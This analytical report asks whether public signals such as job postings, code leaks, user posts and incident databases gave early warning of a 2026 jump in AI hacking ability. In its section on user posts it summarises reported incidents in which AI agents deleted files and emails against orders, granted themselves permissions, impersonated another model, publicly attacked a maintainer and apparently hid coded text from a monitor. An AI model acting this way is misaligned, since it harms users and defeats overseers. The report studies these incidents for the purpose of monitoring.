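The postings were more revealing about new products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and the details pointed to something portable and battery-powered, with a camera and its own AI chip. Another 21 openings were for chip design. OpenAI had seven positions in robotics and Google DeepMind had nine, including some that pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. These are good direction signals because they are specific and public, and they appeared well before there was a product to test.

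Denain and Hutcheson list several limits of job postings. A posting describes a vacancy, not the existing staff, so a team with 20 vacancies might be large and growing or might not exist yet. One posting can lead to one hire, ten or none. Postings often don't make clear whether a job involves a new product or an old one, so they are most informative about new ventures.

Denain and Hutcheson's data make a good test of early warning because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a jump in hacking ability, became public soon afterwards. They concluded that Anthropic was concentrating on its core products. They found five openings for work on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and jobs overseeing the design and construction of data centres. Ten sales jobs dealt with governments, two of them with national security. Nothing in the analysis pointed to a model unusually good at hacking.

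The closest clue was that Anthropic was recruiting people to build training environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. One team was building very realistic environments for long tasks. Such practice could well make a model better at working its way through a computer network. But it could also improve its bookkeeping, and OpenAI was recruiting for similar work with simulators, so the clue wouldn't have pointed specifically to hacking or Anthropic.

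Denain and Hutcheson were studying business strategy, and a search of the same postings for terms such as "exploit development" might have found more. The results would still have been hard to interpret, because AI companies also hire hackers to protect their own systems and to test their models for safety. A scanner would need to repeat the search every week and look for a sudden change at one company that didn't occur at the others.

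Job postings also advertise future work, so they are more useful for projects that take years, such as chips and robots, than for a model that is nearly finished. Somebody who answered an advertisement in March can hardly have helped to train a model that became public that spring. The relevant advertisements would be much older, and Denain and Hutcheson's March snapshot wouldn't include those that had already been filled.

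### Job postings at six Chinese companies

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) applies the approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It examines postings from the companies' careers pages for clues about chips, data centres, products and customers.

Some of the clearest findings were about computing hardware. ByteDance wanted engineers who could speed up models on Nvidia chips, but in another posting it gave priority to people with experience of Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon. DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Z.ai mentioned in a posting that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Postings like these could help officials who monitor export controls, but they don't show how much computing power a company has. Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that Chinese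 companies were renting foreign computing power, and found none in the postings.

Five of the six companies, all but MiniMax, were hiring for coding or coding agents. DeepSeek advertised for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer" to build scaffolds (also called harnesses) for its models. Better scaffolds can also help with hacking, so the posting was a weak direction signal. But it adds little, because nearly every company is working on coding agents.

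The job-posting figures are also easy to misread. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so one or two advertisements could change its results. Wu and colleagues left DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba out of their comparison of sales strategies, partly because a parent company may handle a team's sales. They also found that American companies asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese companies for 1.6, but these averages count postings with no stated requirement as zero. Among postings that state a requirement, the gap shrinks from 3.9 years to 2.1.

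Z.ai provides a test of this second study, whose data date from 23 June, 52 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Wu and colleagues found Z.ai recruiting for coding, robotics and sales to businesses and government bodies, and reported nothing about hacking. Probably no reading of the postings could have done better, since the model's hacking ability surprised even Z.ai. Companies don't advertise for help with abilities they aren't planning to create. If dangerous skills often arise as by-products of general training, job postings won't reveal them even when every company is completely open about its plans.

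### Hiding and faking the signs

All of these traces come from the companies being watched, which can remove or alter them.

| Trace | Grade of signal | How a company could hide it | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for a new model | Existence, plus some details of design | Keep the code private until launch | Add the name of a model that doesn't exist |
| Unnamed model online | Existence, or capability if outsiders test it | Test with selected customers only | Pass requests on to another company's model |
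| Job posting | Direction | Use vague titles, recruiters or contractors | Advertise a job it doesn't intend to fill |

Code is easy to hide. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, could run V4 and train it further on launch day. That is a lot of work for one day, so its programmers probably received the details in advance. A developer that wanted secrecy could share its design privately and have everyone publish at once. MODEL1 became visible because DeepSeek put it in a public library three months early, perhaps through carelessness or because it saw no harm.

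Hiring is harder to hide completely, since a company that wants many applicants has to reach them somehow, but a company can still hide much of it. xAI openly advertised 27 jobs for people to prepare training data, while its competitors, as Denain and Hutcheson note, mostly outsource such work or recruit for it less visibly. Counting advertisements would therefore greatly overstate xAI's reliance on human labelling relative to its competitors. A small team of hackers would be even easier to recruit without advertising, through personal contacts.

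A false signal can be profitable. BestHub links the rumours about Pony Alpha to a 60% rise in Z.ai's share price. That model was real, but a struggling company might be tempted to start a false rumour with a line of code or impressive job postings. Such a rumour would be easy to start and hard to disprove until the promised model failed to appear.

An unnamed model is harder to fake because users can try it, but Xi showed in an experiment that it can be done. Xi ran one of Moonshot's Kimi models behind a service that claimed to be GLM and altered the token counts to match. The tokenizer test accepted the fake, which was exposed only because the model identified itself as Kimi when asked. A determined company could prevent that too. Users made about 300 attempts to get Ox Alpha to identify itself, and none produced a credible answer.

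## What do users' posts on forums and social media show?

A company can keep its code private and recruit quietly, but it can't control what users post about a model after its release. People share screenshots of AI systems doing impressive, strange or alarming things, and any of these screenshots could be the first public evidence of a new ability.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched posts on X for examples of AI "scheming". They define this as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as an AI agent deleting files after its user told it not to. UK AISI funded the project.

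### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. To be included, a post had to mention AI, use a word that suggested either scheming ("sabotage", "without permission") or alarm ("terrifying", "yikes"), and contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. An image or link was required because a transcript is better evidence than a user's description. Links are the most reliable, since a user can doctor a screenshot but not a conversation on the chatbot company's own website.

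The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, removed the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post, including its images, from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

Many of those 895 described the same events as others. One story accounted for 112 posts: an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for building AI agents, deleted a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. To remove duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and reviewed the larger groups individually. This left 698 distinct incidents.

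| Stage | Number left | Yield from the posts collected |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed the first screening | 183,420 | 1 in 18 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 1 in 3,790 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 1 in 4,860 |
| Distinct incidents scoring 7 or more | 30 | 1 in 113,000 |

A person reading one post every ten seconds would need about 13.5 hours to find each incident, so a search like this is practical only if language models do most of the reading.

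The total of 698 incidents includes a few double counts. The researchers counted five posts about Replit, an AI coding tool, as five incidents, although they described two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up. The earliest of the five, from October 2025, described a deleted database that seems to be the one *Fortune* had covered in July. These errors hardly affect the total, but they show that a post can appear months after the event it describes, which would matter a great deal when calculating lead time.

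### How strong the evidence is

On the researchers' scale, a score of 2 means a claim without evidence, and a 3 or 4 means the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete. A 5 requires a clear transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and is hard to explain as an ordinary mistake. The evidence for a 5 may still be partial, or the behaviour minor. A case scored 7 should worry a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour in real use.

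Nearly three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a cutoff of 6, the researchers would have reported 182 incidents instead of 698.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything of the kind.

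To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models, at 0.77 against the experts' consensus.

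This is a good result, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than an expert. The consensus was usually the average of two people's ratings, which is steadier than one person's. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best model, which tends to make the chosen model look better than it is. They picked those posts to include examples of every behaviour, whereas in the real data only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to just one screened post in 1,000, those errors would account for about a fifth of the 895. A convincing fake could also fool both the experts and the model, so their agreement doesn't show that a post is real. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents but didn't routinely contact the people who had posted them.

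### Why the count rose

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI can't explain the whole increase. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% a month after adjusting for the growth in both kinds of post.

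Neither comparison accounts for how many people were using agents. Agents can delete a user's files, which a chatbot without file access can't do, and several popular agent products came out during the study, including OpenClaw and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an agent misbehaves noticeably in one session out of 100,000, growth from 1 million to 5 million sessions a month would raise the number of incidents from 10 to 50 without any change in the agent's behaviour. Only developers know the number of sessions, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate of incidents per session.

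Changes in reporting could have the same effect. After a story like the one about the deleted emails goes viral, other users may watch their own agents more closely and post what they find. Removing duplicates gets rid of copies of the first story but not the new reports it prompts. Users may also have learned to attach clearer screenshots, which would raise their posts' scores. The researchers accept that they can't use their data to distinguish these explanations from a growing tendency to scheme.

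Later counts make steady growth in scheming look less likely. The Centre turned the project into a permanent Loss of Control Observatory, which still relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on the observatory's figures, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. June's total averages about five a day, half the March peak of 10.5. In the 30 days to 7 August, the rate was 11.3 a day. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month after the study ended, the rate would have been nearly 70 a day by then.

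Reddit posts about runaway agents also increased steeply in early 2026. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI from 5.7 million written between January 2025 and June 2026. The increase was steep even as a share of the collection. One user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away. The similar rise on Reddit makes it unlikely that the rise on X is a quirk of that site's users, but growing use of agents would produce a rise on both sites. Rowe and colleagues link the increase to the arrival of OpenClaw and of a Claude feature that lets the model operate a computer.

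### Behaviour that formal tests may miss

Posts are valuable because they come from ordinary use. In a formal evaluation, a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, and testers can only set up the situations they think of. Users found a Gemini agent that changed a settings file to give itself permission to edit code, and an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi that pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. People also tend to notice failures that automated monitors miss. A study of cloud services for generative AI, cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), found that people rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents.

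Even so, most of the 698 incidents reveal little about dangerous capabilities. They show that a model did something its user didn't want, not that it had gained a new ability. Deleting a database, for example, takes very little skill. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that many of the worst cases, including a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, may have happened because an agent misunderstood its task.

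The scoring rules also excluded some of the evidence that a search for dangerous capabilities would need. Claude had to give a 0 to jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards) and other deliberate misuse, unless the model went further than the user had asked. A transcript of a model breaking into a company network on request would normally have scored 0. That rule makes sense in a study of scheming, but a scan for hacking ability would have to reverse it.

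The researchers also didn't match incidents to the dates of official assessments, so the study can't measure lead time or show that posts came first. Experiments had already shown most of the behaviours they list, and the posts confirmed that these also happen outside the laboratory. There were a few possible exceptions. One screenshot seemed to show Claude hiding coded text from a second model that summarises its reasoning for users, but the researchers couldn't verify it.

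This approach has the advantage of speed, at least in principle. The researchers suggest that software could detect an incident within minutes of a post. But somebody has to post first, and for most models that happens only after release, when the developer and sometimes a government institute have already finished their first tests.

Posts also cover some harms better than others. Rowe and colleagues drew their list of 12 types of harm from the posts. The list includes malware and cyberattacks made with AI, but posts about weapons were too rare to get a category. Reddit users mostly write about everyday problems, and the most common label, on 45% of posts, was user frustration. Someone who had got real help with a biological weapon would also have good reason not to post about it.

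Rowe and colleagues checked 100 Reddit posts, half of which the filtering model had kept and half rejected. They put its recall at 97% because it had wrongly rejected only one. But the model rejected about 90% of the whole collection, so the sample underrepresented rejected posts. If one in 50 of all the posts it rejected were relevant, it missed about a fifth of the relevant posts. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single error.

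### Abilities that users found first

Users have sometimes found abilities that developers' tests missed. The best-known case began in July 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had reported that the model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. Players and other early users discovered that GPT-3 could solve many of these problems if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the answer step by step, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, a history of the technique.

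*NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple explanation. If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability

pⁿ

With five steps, raising the model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its overall success rate from 59% to 95%. Writing out the steps breaks one hard question into several easier ones, so a modest improvement on each step greatly improves the final answer.

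Nobody had predicted this ability, and academic groups later rediscovered it under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting came 18 months after the players' discovery. Someone scanning the right forums in 2020 would have learned of the ability well before someone who read only preprints, and about four years before o1 was released.

But a careful scanner could easily have dismissed the discovery at the time. *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, described getting GPT-3 to plan how to add up a list of numbers and then carry out the plan in separate sessions of AI Dungeon. The model still struggled with large sums. One reader tried a similar question and got a useless answer, and the poster replied that the reader might have given up too soon. Another reader suspected that the most impressive examples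 would be those in which people overlooked how much of the work the human had done.

Users were also reporting many other surprises. *GPT 3*, a collection of early experiments, includes Harley Turan's finding that the model could match emoji with plausible colour codes and Sharif Shameem's finding that it could write web page code from a plain description. Programming turned out to matter a great deal and emoji colours did not, but both abilities were new and unexpected. The step-by-step trick meets the hindsight test's requirement of being public and findable, since GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely, but it is much less clear that it stood out among the other reports.

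OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-3 came first but underestimated the model, because the testers had not found the best way to prompt it. Thousands of people experimenting for fun found better ways. Reading users' posts is therefore a promising way to find mistakes in a formal evaluation, even when the posts come later. There was no official assessment of GPT-3 to compare with, so the case has no lead time as defined here. The better arithmetic also wasn't dangerous.

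### Why incident databases are slower

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI. The OECD's monitor finds its entries by searching reputable news media. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public, but it relies heavily on news reports. Journalists prefer stories with a victim or a clear human interest, so an agent that quietly gives itself extra permissions is unlikely to appear in either database.

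Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026. The Loss of Control Observatory logged 464 incidents of one kind of behaviour in June and July. The two use different definitions, and the database covers subjects from deepfakes to police work, including a Californian police officer's use of a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing (Incident 1697, AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). Still, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents.

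Incident records can also lag behind events. In an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) acknowledged that some events surfaced late and that editors processed others well after the first reports. The OECD's monitor recorded the observatory's 300-odd incidents from July as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), dated 29 August. By then the incidents were four to eight weeks old, whereas CAISI's fastest evaluations took a week.

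Laws that require companies to report incidents set shorter deadlines. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to the authorities, so they may help officials but not people who scan public sources.

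For early warning, the definitions matter more than the deadlines. The OECD and the EU count an event only if it has caused harm. California's law makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the AI Incident Database accepts near misses. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI like those in other high-risk industries. If a user discovers that a new model can break into well-defended networks, and tells people before anyone has been hurt, the discovery would not count as an incident under most of these definitions.

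## Did public signs show the 2026 jump in AI hacking ability coming?

Outsiders can follow hacking more closely than any other dangerous ability, because security firms, AI companies and government institutes all publish results on it. A scanner should therefore have its best chance of detecting a jump before official testers do in hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. AISI published an official assessment of the model six days later.

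### Signs from 2024 to early 2026

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent from its security researchers and Google DeepMind, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. By August 2025 Google had credited Big Sleep with finding 20 flaws in open-source software.

In June 2025 an automated system from the start-up XBOW reached first place on the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. XBOW's staff checked the reports before submitting them. Rankings there depend on quantity as well as skill, which favours a system that can test many websites at once. That August DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 of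 the planted flaws and 18 others that were already in the programs.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI to attack about 30 organisations. The AI handled 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). At the end of the year the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that advanced AIs were for the first time discovering large numbers of "zero-days", flaws that a program's own developers don't know about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* later described this as foreshadowing Mythos.

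Two releases in the same week of February 2026 suggested that AI hacking ability was rising. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

All these signs pass the hindsight test because security specialists were discussing them at the time. Each also showed AI doing real security work, so they were more than direction signals. But Big Sleep, XBOW and DARPA's finalists relied heavily on software that experts had built around the models, and people chose the Chinese group's targets. None of these signs showed that a general-purpose model would soon do nearly the whole job by itself, which is what Anthropic reported in April.

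### How AISI fits its trend

A list of impressive feats doesn't show how fast the ability is growing. To measure that, AISI uses a set of self-contained hacking exercises of different lengths. To find the lengths, it timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the others. Each model then attempts them all, and usually does worse as they get longer. In the method that AISI borrowed from METR, the chance that a model completes a task of length L is roughly

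p = σ(k log₂(h/L))

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, k is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. AISI now concentrates on the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter than h. If k is 1, a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time will complete 23-minute tasks 80% of the time.

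This length is the model's time horizon. AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons,

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time d at eight months, which would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

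However, the February estimate was internal, and AISI explained it publicly only in a post that already included results for Mythos. Before that, outsiders had only the eight-month figure in AISI's trends report. But a careful reader could have suspected a faster pace from METR's published results on software tasks, which by AISI's calculation imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

Mythos Preview was far above both of AISI's trends. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. By early April, that horizon would have grown to about 28 minutes at the November rate and 40 minutes at the February rate. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

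This comparison is rough, because AISI's fitted curve doesn't have to pass through Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. AISI also can't give Mythos a reliable horizon, because the longest task in its tests takes 12 hours and Mythos was still succeeding at that length. AISI had already limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the tests difficult. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

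### A jump or a faster trend

Steady doubling makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. A one-off jump raises the line from then on but leaves its slope unchanged, while an acceleration makes the slope steeper. One new model above the old line is consistent with either.

Only later models can show whether a model that is ahead of the trend reflects a one-off jump or a faster pace of progress. Suppose a model is seven months ahead. If it was a one-off jump, the best model a year later will still be seven months ahead. If the pace has doubled, the best model a year later will be 19 months ahead, because 12 months will have brought 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate.

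AISI left open whether the jump marked a new trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also exceeded both earlier trends, which makes a one-off result at one company less likely, but two models from the same spring aren't enough to establish a new one.

Anthropic looked for a change in the slope of its overall capability index, which adapts Ho and colleagues' method and includes private benchmarks. In the *System Card* (2026), the recent slope is between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three earlier models marks the break. Ho and colleagues had set their threshold for detecting a jump at a doubling, so the choice of model determines whether the increase reaches it. Anthropic also had few benchmarks difficult enough to place Mythos accurately on the index. The company credited the gains it could identify to human research and didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

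The best public estimate for hacking came two months after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The whole interval is ahead of the trend, so this counts as a jump. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better on hacking benchmarks, which fits a one-off jump slightly better than a faster trend, though two months is a short time.

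The benchmarks mostly measure how well models build attacks on flaws that someone has already described. The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free usage, so some of the increase probably came from searching harder. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may have been nearly as good at finding flaws. If so, the signs from 2024 and 2025 had already revealed much of that ability.

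### From internal testing to AISI's report

Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. The public first heard of the model on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

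Anthropic published its official account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April. Glasswing is a programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. It began with 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

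AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* followed on 13 April. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that AISI later used on Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. Because neither simulation has active defenders, AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

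| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 48 |
| 10 March or earlier (reported, uncertain) | Anthropic warns US officials | 34 or more |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on the exposed draft | 18 |
| 29 March | Axios reports the private warnings | 15 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and publishes its own test results | 6 |
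| 13 April | AISI publishes its assessment | 0 |

The lead time is 18 days if the exposed draft counts as the first public signal. But the draft was mainly good evidence that the model existed and that its developer was worried about it. As published by Fortune, it named no flaw that Mythos had found and gave no result that outsiders could check. If the signal has to be evidence of capability, the first came on 7 April, when Anthropic gave details of flaws that developers had already repaired. That cuts the lead time to six days, and Anthropic's own formal evaluation was also public by 7 April.

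AISI's first report was quick, but it covered a weaker version of the model than the one Glasswing's partners received, as Epoch AI points out. In May AISI published results for the stronger version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before. These later results came about seven weeks after the draft, mostly because AISI had to test a second version.

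### When the two governments knew

US officials knew about the risk from Mythos before the public did. Axios reported on 29 March that Anthropic had been warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), published on 10 April, credited Axios and dated the warnings to "at least a month ago". That would mean 10 March or earlier, but the original Axios story gave no date for the warnings.

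heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC the company had briefed senior officials before any external release. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that many of its partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. If "any external release" includes those partners, the briefings probably began by the middle of March, which is close to Nolan's date. If the phrase means only the April launch, the briefings could have begun later, but the first warning came no later than 29 March, when Axios reported it.

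A briefing is also much less useful than a chance to test the model. Nine days after the launch, several agencies were still waiting for access, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had complicated the talks over access by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, still didn't have the model. The National Security Agency was already using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. So some parts of the government had detailed knowledge of the model while others had to rely on Anthropic's account.

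It is less clear when Britain's AISI got Mythos. AISI very probably had the model before the announcement, but neither AISI nor Anthropic has published the date. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. AISI later described the work behind its April report as pre-deployment testing, and Anthropic's system card of 7 April mentions government organisations among the outside testers.

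In January a British minister told parliament that the government's policy is to give no "running commentary" on which models it can test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June a minister did tell the House of Lords that AISI had tested Mythos before its launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but that discussion was mostly about Mythos 5.

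Fortune reported the leak 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos and, if Nolan's date is right, at least 16 days after the first warning to US officials. Those officials learned little about the model from the story. It is unclear whether AISI learned more, because nobody has published the date that would settle this. The story was most useful to people with no private access.

Britain's early access wasn't permanent either. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which it described as a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI could report on Mythos Preview within six days largely because it had early access. If it has to start on launch day, outsiders will have more time to report first, at least on models they can use.

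### Was the leak a scanning success?

The case for calling it a success is fairly good. According to Nolan, close to 3,000 unpublished files were in the data store, which anyone could search. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found and reviewed the material. A program that regularly checked AI companies' websites for newly exposed files might have found the draft too, perhaps earlier. The draft would have stood out among ordinary preprints and forum posts because in it a leading developer called its own model dangerous.

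The draft was public only by mistake, because Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default and nobody had changed the setting. The company closed public access to the files on the day Fortune told it about the problem. Horizon scanners can look for mistakes like this, but they can't predict when the next one will happen or whether the exposed files will include anything important. A government institute might also reasonably hesitate to search for documents that companies have exposed by accident, especially when it depends on those companies for access to their models.

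The source of the information matters even more, because nobody outside Anthropic had worked out from public clues that Mythos could hack. Anthropic's staff had tested the model and written down their conclusions, and outsiders read the draft 12 days before the company's announcement. The leak reflects well on the journalists and on the researchers who found the files, but it is poor evidence that scanning can detect an ability that a developer hasn't already measured.

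Readers also had to decide whether to believe the draft. DeepSeek's leaked claims about V4 that January had turned out to be overstated, and an AI company can profit from describing its product as frighteningly powerful. After the announcement, one US official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics". Investors took the leak seriously at once, and shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell by between 5% and 11%, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). But investors were partly worried that AI would reduce demand for security products, so the fall did not measure how well Mythos could hack.

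AISI's tests gave outsiders a firmer reason to believe Anthropic and showed where the model was weak. The draft had described Mythos as far ahead of its competitors, but by May, GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos that AISI tested. The draft's claim was more accurate for the stronger version of Mythos. In XBOW's tests, Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but letting GPT-5.5 work longer for the same cost was often as good or better, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

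### Whether public trends gave fair warning

By February 2026, a company's head of security could have known from public sources alone that AI was finding many real flaws, that attackers were using it, and that its abilities were growing quickly. That was enough to justify installing security updates faster and limiting access to important systems, even without knowing the next model's name or launch date. AISI recommended much the same basic measures after testing Mythos.

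Some evidence also suggests that part of the danger was already public. The security firm AISLE found that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, but AISLE had first picked out the sections of code containing those flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the difficult part is locating a flaw among millions of lines of code and then proving that an attacker could use it. Mythos did both by itself, according to Anthropic. AISLE's result shows that older models had one of the necessary skills, which made an advance like Mythos more plausible but didn't show that it was close.

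The trends were much worse at predicting the size and timing of the jump. If Mythos was seven months ahead, someone extending the earlier trend would have expected a model like it in about November 2026. Epoch AI's interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027, so an organisation that planned its defences around the trend would have been at least three months late. Even this overstates how well a forecaster could have done, because Epoch AI used some benchmarks that came out only after Mythos. In March, most of the available tests were too easy to distinguish very good hacking ability from exceptional ability.

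The trends also didn't indicate which company would be first. Denain and Hutcheson's snapshot of job postings from that month had no sign of an unusual hacking model at Anthropic. In February, OpenAI might have seemed more likely to be first, since it had just given a model its "High" rating and had directly trained that model to find flaws.

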